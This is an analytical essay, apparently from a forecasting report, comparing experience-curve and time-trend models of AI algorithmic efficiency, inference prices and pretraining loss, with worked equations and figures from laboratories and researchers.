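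If developers went back from training runs of 10²² FLOP to runs of 10²⁰ FLOP, the efficiency gain from Transformers over LSTMs would fall from about 3,200× to 540×, even though the developers would have more experience than before. Forecasting from cumulative compute therefore requires separate evidence that past computing helps researchers find new methods.

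## Cumulative research compute as the source of new algorithms

Researchers find new training methods largely by running experiments, and what they learn stays useful afterward. Cumulative research compute is therefore a natural input for an experience curve. Whitfill and colleagues use this idea to model algorithmic efficiency with an equation from the economics of ideas. The experience curve and the time trend are both special cases of that equation.

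### From experiments to an experience curve

The equation is

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = k\,A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

where, as before, *A* is algorithmic efficiency, *E* is yearly research compute, β sets how quickly further gains get harder and λ sets how strongly extra experiments speed up progress. *k* is a constant.

If λ is 1, moving every *A* to the left and integrating gives

$$A^{\beta} = A_0^{\beta} + \beta k\,(X - X_0)$$

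where *X* is cumulative research compute. As *X* grows, the starting values matter less and less, and *A* becomes proportional to *X* raised to the power 1/β. This is Wright's law with an experience exponent of 1/β.

When research compute grows steadily, the growth rate of efficiency settles at a constant value, by the same reasoning as for chip density:

$$g_A = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\,g_E$$

Here *g* is the logarithmic growth rate. If research compute grows 4.1× a year and efficiency grows 2.83× a year, λ/β is 0.74, the same exponent as in the earlier slowdown example.

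If λ is below 1, each year's research compute has to be raised to the power λ before it is added up, so the plain total no longer determines efficiency. Suppose λ is 0.5 and a laboratory has 100 units of research compute. Using 10 units a year for ten years adds 10 × √10, or about 32, to the adjusted total, while using all 100 in one year adds only 10. Using compute faster wastes effort on duplicated work and on experiments that start before earlier results are in.

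If λ and β are both zero, the equation reduces to *dA*/*dt* = *kA*. This is the time trend, in which efficiency grows at the same rate regardless of compute. Values in between respond to a slowdown, but more slowly than the experience curve. In the table, growth in yearly compute again drops from 4.1× to 2×, and λ/β is 0.74 in every row but the last.

| λ | β | Efficiency gain after five years |
|---|---|---|
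| 1 | 1.36 | 17× |
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 26× |
| 0.25 | 0.34 | 43× |
| Time trend | | 181× |

All four rows fit the years before the slowdown equally well. The first three eventually reach the same growth rate of about 1.7× a year, but the earlier, faster growth lasts longer when λ is low.

### A forecast of ability from compute

Whitfill and colleagues combined this equation with a second assumption, that an AI agent's time horizon depends only on effective compute. The growth rate of the time horizon is then

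$$g_Y = \gamma\left(g_C + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\,g_E\right)$$

where *Y* is the time horizon, *C* is training compute and γ is the percentage rise in time horizon for each one per cent rise in training compute with the same methods. They also assume that training compute and experimental compute grow at the same rate. Halving that rate then halves the growth of the time horizon, because it slows both training runs and the discovery of new methods.

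In the OpenAI data from 2018 to 2025, compute and time horizon grew at nearly the same rate, so γ(1 + λ/β) must be close to 1. With γ estimated at 0.454, λ/β is about 1.2.

The forecast requires γ to stay constant, which was tested on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families using 30 data points, each pairing a model's training compute with its time horizon. Most of the time horizons were inferred from scores on other benchmarks. After each combination of family and benchmark was given its own starting level, a single slope explained 90.6 per cent of the remaining variation (R² = 0.906).

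The gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models. One likely reason is that Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, which left the largest model short of data. Whitfill and colleagues therefore replaced each model's actual compute with the least compute that could have reached the same pretraining loss, and R² rose to 0.949.

A curve in which γ declines as compute rises fits slightly better still, with an R² of 0.972, but it changes the forecast considerably. The slowdown in OpenAI's projected compute delays week-long tasks by seven years if γ declines, compared with two years if γ is constant. The forecast given earlier, in which agents succeed at half of month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029, uses constant γ.

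None of this confirms that research compute drives algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues start from the steady growth of both compute and time horizon, but a model in which algorithms improve with calendar time would produce the same trends. They acknowledge that the check on Llama and Qwen cannot distinguish their model from others with a constant γ.

The forecast depends heavily on what is assumed to drive algorithmic progress. Suppose training compute has been growing 4.1× a year and algorithmic efficiency 3.5×, as Whitfill and colleagues estimate. Halving compute growth would slow the time horizon's growth by 50 per cent if new algorithms come from cumulative research compute, but by only about 26 per cent if algorithms improve with time alone.

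### Researchers as a second input

Experiments also need people to design them. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues replace *E* with a mixture of compute and researchers, *E*^(1−α)*L*^α, where *L* is the number of researchers and α is their share. Efficiency growth becomes

$$g_A = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\left[(1-\alpha)\,g_E + \alpha\,g_L\right]$$

They take α as 0.67 and λ/β as 0.95 from earlier work on OpenAI, and assume OpenAI's staff grows 1.6× a year. Halving compute growth while hiring continues would then slow the time horizon's growth by about 45 per cent, close to the original 50 per cent.

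The change is larger for efficiency, because much of the 45 per cent comes directly from smaller training runs. If research compute grows 4.1× a year, these values imply that efficiency grows 2.1× a year. Halving compute growth reduces this to 1.7×, a fall of 30 per cent in logarithms. A forecaster fitting an experience curve to compute alone would measure an exponent of 0.53, although compute's own effect is only 0.31. The rest comes from researchers, whose numbers happened to grow over the same period.

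The formula also assumes that researchers can replace compute to a moderate degree. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If compute becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to labour, a company that minimises its costs will use σ per cent more compute per worker. Compute and labour are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1, in which case a shortage of either limits output.

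The next table shows what happens to research effort when labour increases but compute does not, if the two start out equally important.

| σ | Ten times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2× |
| 1 | 3.2× | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3× | No limit |

Two years ago this was mostly a question about hiring. It now also determines how much progress AI researchers could make without more chips.

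Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and they measured how far each company shifted towards compute. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

The answer depended on how they counted compute. When they counted raw operations, σ was 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes. Counting instead how many experiments near the size of the largest training runs a company could afford gave a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that labour cannot replace experiments at all. The two results differ because operations became cheaper while frontier runs grew so large that the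 price of one frontier-sized experiment rose faster than wages.

The data are too weak to show which of these results is right. Whitfill and Wu had one report of OpenAI's split between research and training compute, for 2024, and applied that split to every company and year. They therefore assumed that the number of frontier-sized experiments never changed, which they warn could make the second estimate badly wrong. The split is also in doubt. They put research compute at a third of training compute, but *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside final training runs.

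### How much compute past innovations needed

Another approach to the dispute is to look at individual inventions. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pretraining innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and, for each one, adds up the compute used for the experiments in the paper that introduced it.

Nine of the 36 innovations needed a negligible number of operations. Most of these were ways to spread the same calculation across many chips, so their inventors needed a lot of hardware but only for a short time. Among the others, compute use grew 2.53× a year (95 per cent confidence interval 1.86× to 3.38×). About half of the 36 would have been possible under a limit equal to GPT-2's training compute, or with only eight Nvidia H100 chips. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

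This is good evidence that many useful ideas can start small, but the count weights all innovations equally. Two changes produced most of the scale-dependent gains described earlier. The Transformer used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which is within the GPT-2 limit, but Chinchilla rebalancing used about 10²³, which is well above it. Recent innovations also used far more compute. Seven of the eight from 2024, the last year on the list, used more than 6 × 10²² FLOP, so a limit that would have blocked half the list would have blocked nearly all of that year's innovations. If the trends continued to 2028, the median innovation among those that use significant compute would need about 10²⁴ FLOP.

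Barnett's figures also exclude failed experiments, and often exclude the later work that showed a method still helped in large models. Actual research compute was therefore higher, perhaps much higher. But the inventors had little reason to save compute, and under a strict limit they would probably have run smaller experiments and stopped unpromising ones sooner.

The growth rate is relevant to Whitfill and Wu's two ways of counting. If useful experiments had to be nearly as large as frontier runs, their compute should have grown about as fast, at 4× to 5× a year. Barnett's 2.53× is well below that. Over the seven years from the Transformer to DeepSeek-V3, the difference between 2.53× and 4.1× a year compounds to almost 30-fold. This suggests that inventing a method takes a shrinking fraction of the compute used in a frontier run, though confirming that the method works at full scale may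 not.

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible. Contributors cut the training time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under 2 minutes by April 2026. Later in the contest, each further 1 per cent improvement took roughly 16 hours of human work, and this hardly changed as the training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. Two of the most prolific contributors had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing, and one of them thought the bottleneck was ideas.

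Each percentage gain took the same research input, which means that β is close to zero, at least over this one doubling of speed. However, contributors could test an idea on this tiny model in minutes, which helps explain why compute didn't hold them back. The contest shows what research looks like when experiments need very little compute, which is not the case at the frontier.

### The return to research

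*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* treats total research effort as a single input, so it doesn't have to settle how compute and labour combine. It estimates the growth of effort by weighting the growth of each component by its share of spending. The return to research, which corresponds to λ/β, is then the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort.

Staff at the leading laboratories have grown 2× to 3× a year, and the supply of AI chips has grown about 3.3× a year. The study therefore uses 3× a year for research effort. It also uses 3× a year for algorithmic efficiency, which gives a return of ln 3/ln 3, or 1, meaning that doubling research effort would eventually double efficiency.

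This estimate rests on rough inputs. If efficiency grew 10× a year, as in Anson Ho's personal estimate, the return would be 2.1. Using AI agents for research also adds to research effort. The study had no data on how much laboratories spend on these agents, though it quotes OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort has recently been growing much faster than 3× a year, the return is lower than estimated.

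### Two forecasting models

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI could affect the economy, uses the same equation but with money as the input:

$$\frac{1}{S}\frac{dS}{dt} = \theta\,S^{-\phi}\,I^{\lambda}\;\frac{\ln S_{\max} - \ln S}{\ln S_{\max} - \ln S_0}$$

*S* is software efficiency, *I* is yearly spending on software research and θ is a constant. The exponent φ has the same role as β. The fraction at the end starts at 1 and falls to zero as efficiency approaches a maximum, *S*_max.

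The default λ is 0.14. It combines an estimate of 0.4 for human labour, based on the chess program Stockfish, with an assumption that research labour rises much less than proportionally with spending. Doubling the research budget therefore speeds up progress by only 10 per cent at first. With φ at 0.32, the long-run exponent on spending is 0.44 if the ceiling is still far away.

In Epoch AI's model, efficiency initially grows at 70 per cent a year in 2025. If maximum efficiency is 10,000 times the 2025 level and spending stays constant from then on, growth falls to about 25 per cent a year by the time efficiency has risen tenfold. Epoch AI describes the maximum as highly speculative and lets users set it anywhere from 50 times to 100 million times the 2025 level. Plain time trends and plain experience curves have no maximum.

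*GATE* counts only money, so it does not need to specify whether the money pays for people, experiments or AI agents. But its default exponent comes from a period when the money paid mostly for people and chips. If better agents let a dollar buy far more research, that exponent will be too low.

The *AI Futures Model* (2025) tracks these inputs separately. It starts from METR's trend in time horizons but makes progress depend on effective compute instead of the date, so progress falls below the trend if growth in compute or hiring slows, and rises above it if research is automated. The model distinguishes coding ability, which lets a laboratory run experiments faster, from "research taste", which means choosing better experiments and learning more from each one.

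Better coding helps less and less because the laboratory runs short of compute for experiments, whereas better research taste gets more out of the same compute. Whether progress accelerates therefore depends mainly on whether AI's research taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. There is little direct data on either rate, and the modellers say many of their parameter values are intuitive guesses.

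The forecast is also sensitive to the model's structure. Its median date for full automation of coding is about three to five years later than in the previous model, from April 2025. Most of this change came from modeling research automation differently, and much less came from new evidence about AI.

### When AI does the research

Algorithmic efficiency affects how many AI researchers a laboratory can run on the same chips. Suppose that these systems can do everything human researchers do, that their number rises in proportion to *A*, and that they can make up for a fixed supply of experimental compute. (The second assumption requires better algorithms to make models cheaper to run as well as to train.) Research effort then grows with efficiency itself, and the equation becomes

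$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

Efficiency growth speeds up if λ is greater than β and slows down if λ is smaller. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* states the same condition in terms of the return to research, which must be above 1 for progress to accelerate.

With λ at 1, each doubling of efficiency would take 13 per cent less time than the one before if the return were 1.25, and 26 per cent more if it were 0.75. If the return were exactly 1, the doubling time would be constant, so a time trend would be correct by coincidence.

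An experience curve fitted to compute would be wrong in all these cases, because it assumes that a laboratory with a fixed supply of chips gains experience at a fixed pace. For a return of 0.75, it would predict that each doubling takes 2.5 times as long as the last, instead of 26 per cent longer. The available estimates do not show whether the return is above or below 1. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses 1, Whitfill and colleagues' labour model uses 0.95, and *GATE* cites about 1.25 for human research across several kinds of software.

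If compute and labour are instead complements, even an unlimited number of AI researchers would raise research effort only by a limited amount, such as the factor of 2 in the earlier table. Efficiency would grow faster for a while and then return to a pace set by experimental compute. An experience curve would underestimate the level of efficiency but get its long-run growth about right.

Partial automation has a similar limit. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models research as a large set of complementary tasks, some of which only humans can do. More efficient AI adds labour to the tasks AI can already do, while more capable AI reduces the share of tasks that need people. Because the tasks are complements, efficiency gains lose value as the human-only tasks become the bottleneck. The model leaves out the different roles of compute in research, so it cannot show whether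 chips would also become a bottleneck.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* roughly estimates the feedback from AI to AI research. It measures AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Multiplying effective compute by 2.7 raises the index by about 6.5 points. With a return to research of 1, progress would sustain its own acceleration if each additional point made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. The study estimates that the gain per point has been around 9 per cent since coding agents appeared, and is rising.

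At 9 per cent, a 1 per cent gain in efficiency leads to better AI, which eventually adds another 0.59 per cent, then 0.34 per cent and so on, for a total of 2.4 per cent. So even feedback too weak to sustain an acceleration could more than double the long-run effect of any other improvement. Neither a constant rate per year nor an exponent estimated before 2025 would include this effect.

OpenAI has published some of the most detailed evidence on how much research AI now does. By mid-August 2026, its agents were completing 3.1 workdays for every human workday, according to *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026). *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes this as more than three days of research output. In the idea-production equation, however, agent-workdays are an input, and three of them may yield more or fewer new methods than three days of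 a researcher's time.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". According to Gear Live (2026), the company defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is well short of full automation. By mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher using coding agents was spending more than $600 a day on tokens, and the top tenth were spending more than $7,000. A staff count therefore no longer includes all the labour going into research.

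AI will probably improve some parts of model training much more than others, which could produce a burst of progress that then fades. Suppose half the cost of training comes from parts that AI can improve and half from parts that it can't. Making the first half ten times cheaper would raise overall efficiency 1.8-fold, but further improvements to that half could never raise it more than 2-fold in total. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls this a growth spurt. A forecaster who saw only the first year of the spurt could mistake it for a permanently faster trend.

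AI agents may also need a lot of experimental compute. In one test on the NanoGPT speedrun, six AI models each had up to $10,000 to improve a record from March 2026. Experiments accounted for 70 to 90 per cent of the cost of most runs, although a better set-up would probably have reduced this share. The two best models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which newer models have since replaced, sped up training by about 1 and 1.5 per cent. They were more cost-effective than people up to a budget of roughly $2,000 to $3,000, but less cost-effective at larger budgets.

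OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. As agents do more of the research, "research compute" becomes a less consistent measure, because it includes both experiments and the agents that design them. If a laboratory moves chips from experiments to agents, its cumulative total doesn't change, but its rate of progress could rise or fall. Estimating an exponent for this new kind of research requires separate figures for the two uses, which the leading laboratories have not published.

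## Deployment volume and the price of running models

Running an AI model to answer users' requests is called inference, and providers usually charge for it by the token. Inference resembles factory production more than any other part of AI does. Providers produce trillions of units of a countable product, their engineers learn from heavy use which requests tie up the most hardware, and the revenue pays for improvements. If experience curves apply anywhere in AI, they should apply to inference, with total tokens served as the measure of cumulative experience.

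### Which savings depend on volume

Batching depends on volume most directly. To produce a token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, and it can use one reading for many users' requests. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) cites a test of medical models in which raising the number of simultaneous requests from 8 to 48 cut costs by a factor of 2.6. In a simple model of this saving, each reading costs *F*, each request adds *v*, and the cost per token with *n* simultaneous requests is

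$$c(n) = \frac{F}{n} + v$$

The measured saving implies that *v* is about 4 per cent of *F*. Increasing the number of requests beyond 48 could therefore lower the cost by at most another third.

Batching also depends on current traffic, not on the cumulative total. A provider that lost half its customers would have emptier batches and higher costs per token, despite having more experience than ever. Caching depends on current traffic in a similar way. The provider stores intermediate results for text it has processed, such as a document that many users ask about, and reuses them when the text comes up again. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) puts the price of cached tokens at about a tenth of the normal price.

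Other savings come mainly from research. Quantisation stores a model's parameters with fewer bits, and *Photons = Tokens* (2026) lists the move from 16-bit to 4-bit arithmetic among the causes of falling prices. Quantisation works equally well however many customers a provider has. The mixture-of-experts model DeepSeek-V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, which Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, counts as an 18-fold saving in compute. Its developers chose that design before anyone used the model. Distilling a large model into a smaller one requires the large model to be good, but it doesn't require many customers.

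High expected volume can still encourage this research, as it seems to have done at the chemical producer that Sinclair and colleagues studied. Volume may also supply useful data. In speculative decoding, for example, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together. A provider could use records of users' requests to train a better drafting model, which would be learning by doing in Wright's sense.

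### The price of a fixed level of ability

Epoch AI tracked the price per token of models that matched earlier models' scores on six benchmarks. Matching GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023 and $0.12 in December 2024. The fitted trend for that score is a 40-fold fall each year. Across all the scores tracked, the yearly fall ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold. The fastest rate comes from four models released over seven months, and Epoch AI was unsure whether the steepest falls would last.

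A price per token doesn't show how many tokens a model uses, so Gundlach and colleagues calculated the cost of running whole benchmarks, with prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They compared models that had improved on earlier ones in either score or price.

| Benchmark | Yearly fall in cost at a fixed score | 90% confidence interval | Open-weight models only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 5.3× | 2.4× to 11.5× | 4.6× |
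| AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7× | 5.3× to 25.9× | 4.7× |
| SWE-bench Verified (software engineering) | 4.7× | 0.7× to 32× | Too few models |

The result depends on which models are included. The GPQA figure drops to 3.8× with every model in the data and to 1.2× with every open-weight model. The result also depends on the level of ability, as costs fell 31× a year in the highest band of GPQA scores but only 1.7× in the lowest.

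Anyone can run an open-weight model, so its price should stay close to the cost of serving it. Gundlach and colleagues therefore used these models to remove most of the effect of competition, then divided by the improvement in chips. This leaves about 3.2× a year for better algorithms. (Using Epoch AI's newer estimate for chips, 1.49× a year, would give 3.1×.)

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* treats this rate as agreeing with the 2.7× a year that Ho and colleagues found for pretraining. If both rates come from the same research, there is little left for deployment volume to explain. But the two rates need not match. With Chinchilla's balance of model size and data, a 2.7× saving in training would make models only 1.6× cheaper to run. The remaining factor of about 2 could come from distillation, better model designs, or lessons learned in serving users.

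Prices fell at different rates for different ability levels, which limits how much of the fall could come from cheaper serving. Better batching and server software should help weak and strong models to a similar degree. If so, these improvements and cheaper chips together reduced costs by at most 1.7× a year, the rate at which prices fell in the lowest ability band, unless providers kept part of the saving as higher margins.

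A few prices for unchanged models suggest the opposite. In Epoch AI's data, the price of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 fell from $0.35 to $0.22 per million tokens between December 2023 and April 2024. That is an annual rate of decline of nearly 4×, and it can't have come from a better model. Cheaper serving could explain it, but so could a few months of competition between hosts.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) puts the overall trend at very roughly 5× to 10× a year. In its example from FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27 per cent in April 2025. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, but its tokens cost nearly three times as much, so the total cost fell only about threefold. The essay also says that Epoch AI's earlier price study ignored reasoning models and was probably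 unusually vulnerable to developers tuning their models for benchmarks.

### Cheaper tokens and more expensive tasks

Gundlach and colleagues report that the cost of running the best available model on these benchmarks rose by 3× to 18× a year, even as the cost of any given ability fell. The best models had become larger and reasoned for longer. About half of the measured progress on GPQA Diamond was associated with higher spending per run.

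Gartner (2026), a consultancy, estimates that agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, need 5 to 30 times as many tokens per task as an ordinary chatbot. If the price per token halves but a task takes ten times as many tokens, the task costs five times as much. An experience curve fitted to token prices would show rapid learning even as customers' bills rose.

### What prices hide

Gundlach and colleagues found only one case of a developer changing the price of an existing closed model, so price data, as with Nvidia's chips, would miss most reductions in the cost of running a given model. Prices can also fall without any learning. Du finds that prices began to fall faster in May 2024, when the Chinese company DeepSeek entered the market with a very cheap model, and attributes the change to competition.

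DeepSeek later offered its R1 reasoning model at $0.55 per million input tokens, against $15 for OpenAI's o1. Du takes this as proof that the high price of reasoning reflected market power. Market power probably explains part of the price gap, but R1 may also have been cheaper to run, so the gap doesn't measure OpenAI's margin.

Prices fall much more slowly in Du's own trends than in the others, halving every 1.10 years for cheap models and every 1.55 years for mid-priced ones. Du's trends are based on what developers charge for a class of product, without holding ability fixed. Sorting models into classes by price also limits how far prices within a class can fall.

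Price and volume also affect each other. Willison (2025) quotes a rule from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the cost of a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months and that lower prices lead to much more use. This is a time trend in which volume grows because prices fall.

### A rough exponent from Google's figures

Google has disclosed both a change in cost and a series of token volumes. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in the *Q4 earnings call* that the company had cut the unit cost of serving its Gemini models by 78 per cent over 2025, which makes serving about 4.5 times as efficient. He credited better models, greater efficiency and higher utilisation. Utilisation can't rise above 100 per cent, so keeping a server busy all the time instead of 40 per cent of the time would cut its cost per token by at most a factor of 2.5.

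The volumes below come from Google's *I/O 2026* (2026), Pichai's remarks to investors, including *Q1 2026 earnings call* (2026) and *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026), and three news reports. Two of the reports are from The Decoder, *Google processed nearly one quadrillion tokens in June, doubling May's total* and *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month*. The third, Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026), provides the latest figure. The last column covers only customers who use Google's models through its programming interfaces (APIs).

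| Date | All Google products, per month | APIs, per minute |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 9.7 trillion | |
| May 2025 | 480 trillion | |
| June 2025 | 980 trillion | |
| Third quarter of 2025 | | 7 billion |
| October 2025 | 1,300 trillion | |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | | 10 billion |
| First quarter of 2026 | | 16 billion |
| May 2026 | 3,200 trillion | 19 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | | 22 billion |
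| October 2026 | | 32 billion |

An experience curve needs the cumulative total, which Google doesn't publish. Suppose that volume grew smoothly between the dates in the table, and that before May 2024 it had grown as fast as in the following year. Google would then have served about 340 trillion tokens by the end of 2024 and 10,700 trillion by the end of 2025, a 31-fold rise. The experience exponent is

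$$b = \frac{\ln 4.5}{\ln 31} \approx 0.44$$

so each doubling of tokens served went with a 26 per cent fall in unit cost. That is a believable learning rate, but other reasonable ways of counting experience give very different answers.

| Measure of experience | Growth in 2025 | Exponent |
|---|---|---|
| API tokens only | 52× | 0.38 |
| Tokens across all products | 31× | 0.44 |
| Requests, if each used five times as many tokens in 2025 as before | 7× | 0.77 |
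| Tokens across all products, with ten times as much experience before 2025 | 4× | 1.1 |

The first row uses an estimate of growth in API volume by the investor Tunguz (2026) and assumes that the cumulative total grew at the same rate. The third row allows for a change in the product. The Decoder cites a measurement showing that Gemini 2.5 Flash, a reasoning model, used about 17 times as many tokens as its predecessor, so the doubling of Google's volume in June 2025 may partly reflect longer answers. The last row allows for what Google's engineers had already learned from running other large AI systems.

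Counting the whole industry's tokens would probably give a different exponent, but nobody publishes that total. Microsoft's volume grew much more slowly than Google's. Microsoft reported serving over 100 trillion tokens in a quarter through one of its platforms, five times as many as a year earlier (quoted in Tunguz, 2025, *One trillion tokens per day. Is that a lot?*).

Shortages add another problem, because when every chip is busy, greater efficiency automatically raises volume. A method that halves the compute per token lets the same chips serve twice as many tokens. Pichai said in July 2026 that Google was still short of computing capacity.

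### Volume or years?

Google's costs in 2026 could test the time trend against the experience curve. The time trend predicts another 78 per cent fall. If token volume keeps growing as it did between October 2025 and May 2026, about 4.4-fold a year, an experience curve with an exponent of 0.44 predicts a 54 per cent fall. But the version that assumes more experience before 2025 predicts an 81 per cent fall, because its cumulative total grows faster in 2026 than it did in 2025. Whether the experience curve predicts a slowdown therefore depends on the starting total, which has not been published.

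The partial evidence from 2026 is just as ambiguous. In late April, Pichai said that Google had cut the cost of its main AI answers in Search by more than 30 per cent since moving them to Gemini 3. One of the two Search features had switched about three months earlier. Over three months, the time trend predicts a 32 per cent fall and the experience curve with an exponent of 0.44 predicts 19 per cent, so the time trend is closer. Over the roughly five months between Gemini 3's launch and Pichai's statement, the predictions are 47 and 30 per cent, so the experience curve is closer.

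On present data, deployment volume does not predict the price of running models better than calendar time does. A yearly rate is more practical for a short forecast because researchers have measured it directly. The estimates range widely, from roughly 5× to 10× a year, and apply only to a fixed level of ability. A forecast based on the yearly rate could still fail if growth in use slowed sharply. A better test would need a provider's costs, cumulative volume and server utilization for one unchanged model over its whole time in service.

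## Testing the models when the pace changed: pretraining loss from 2022 to 2026

A time trend and an experience curve give different forecasts only when the pace changes, and public data on AI long showed no clear change. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which OpenAI published in November 2026, gives the pretraining loss of the company's base models since GPT-3.5, and the series has a sharp break. OpenAI released the data as a first step towards safety standards that developers could share. Because the break is in the output of research and training, it tests the two models only as far as outsiders know what happened to the inputs.

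OpenAI reports loss as log-perplexity, which is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A log-perplexity of 0.90 corresponds to a typical probability of 41 per cent for the right token, and 0.76 to 47 per cent.

### From loss to effective compute

Efficiency forecasts are about compute, so the losses need converting. Loss falls as a power law in compute, as Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, sets out. With irreducible loss *E* and slope α, two models with losses *L*₁ and *L*₂ differ in effective compute by

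$$\frac{C_2}{C_1} = \left(\frac{L_1 - E}{L_2 - E}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

GPT-4.5, from February 2025, had a loss of 0.876, and GPT-6.2 Astra, from November 2026, had a loss of 0.761, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on both laboratories' charts. If *E* is 0.4 and α is 0.093, the slope that Gundlach and colleagues measured for a modern Transformer, the ratio in brackets is 0.476/0.361, or 1.32. Raising it to the power 1/0.093 gives about 20, so GPT-6.2 Astra would have had about 20 times GPT-4.5's effective compute.

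Neither assumption is secure. Gundlach and colleagues measured their slope on web text with very small models, whereas OpenAI's test text is computer code. The equation that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to larger models implies a slope of about 0.15. Nobody outside OpenAI can say what the floor, *E*, is for this text, and Pachocki lists the unknown floor among the difficulties.

| Irreducible loss *E* | Gain if α = 0.093 | Gain if α = 0.15 |
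|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5× | 2.6× |
| 0.4 | 20× | 6.3× |
| 0.6 | 330× | 36× |

The conversion also gives effective compute, not algorithmic efficiency. Calculating efficiency requires dividing by the growth in run size, which OpenAI has not published. If GPT-6.2 Astra's run was ten times the size of GPT-4.5's, a 20-fold gain in effective compute leaves a factor of 2 for better methods and data, or 1.5× a year. If the runs were the same size, better methods and data account for the full factor of 20, or 5.5× a year. Raschka's only complaint about OpenAI's chart was that it lacked a version with training compute on the horizontal axis.

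### The break, and what a forecaster would have missed

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the 13 models for METR. Each loss was measured on the same held-out text from OpenAI's codebase. Two straight lines that meet in February 2026 fit the losses well. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 per year before then and by about 0.156 per year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. METR estimated a speed-up of roughly 4 to 10 times, according to 机器之心. The fit excludes OpenAI's newest internal model, which had reached a log-perplexity of 0.732.

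If GPT-6.2 Astra lies on the second line, loss was about 0.88 at the break. Extending the first line to November 2026 gives 0.86, but the actual loss was 0.761, so a time trend would have missed by 0.10. At the old pace, loss would not have reached 0.761 until about 2031. Under the worked example's assumptions, the miss equals a factor of 14 in effective compute within a single year, or a factor of 5 with the steeper slope. Even with the generous yearly noise assumed earlier for algorithmic efficiency, the error is roughly three to five standard deviations.

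The three researchers fitted both lines together, so later data influenced the early line and this isn't quite a true hindcast. The early slope also depends heavily on its first point. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Two years after GPT-4, the base model of o3 was still at 0.902. A forecaster who started with GPT-4 would have drawn a flatter line and missed by more.

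Part of that plateau may be an artefact of a change in OpenAI's tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) raises the concern that the figures don't correct for this change. If the new tokenizer cut the same code into 10 per cent fewer tokens, each token would carry more information, and GPT-4's 0.91 would become 1.01 on the new scale. Loss would then have improved a lot from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, even though the reported figures look flat. But the tokenizer can't explain why loss barely moved between GPT-4o in 2024 and GPT-5.2 in late 2025, unless OpenAI changed it again.

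### Did compute change pace too?

An experience curve based on the world's cumulative compute would have done no better than the time trend. Epoch AI's estimate of total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with no break comparable to the one in loss. At that rate, the early fall in loss of 0.022 a year works out to 0.018 for each 2.7-fold rise in capacity. Capacity would have had to grow nearly 600-fold to produce the 0.117 fall that METR's second line shows over nine months, but it grew about 2.5-fold. Both models forecast a loss of 0.86 because, as Sahal showed, they are equivalent when cumulative compute grows exponentially at a steady rate.

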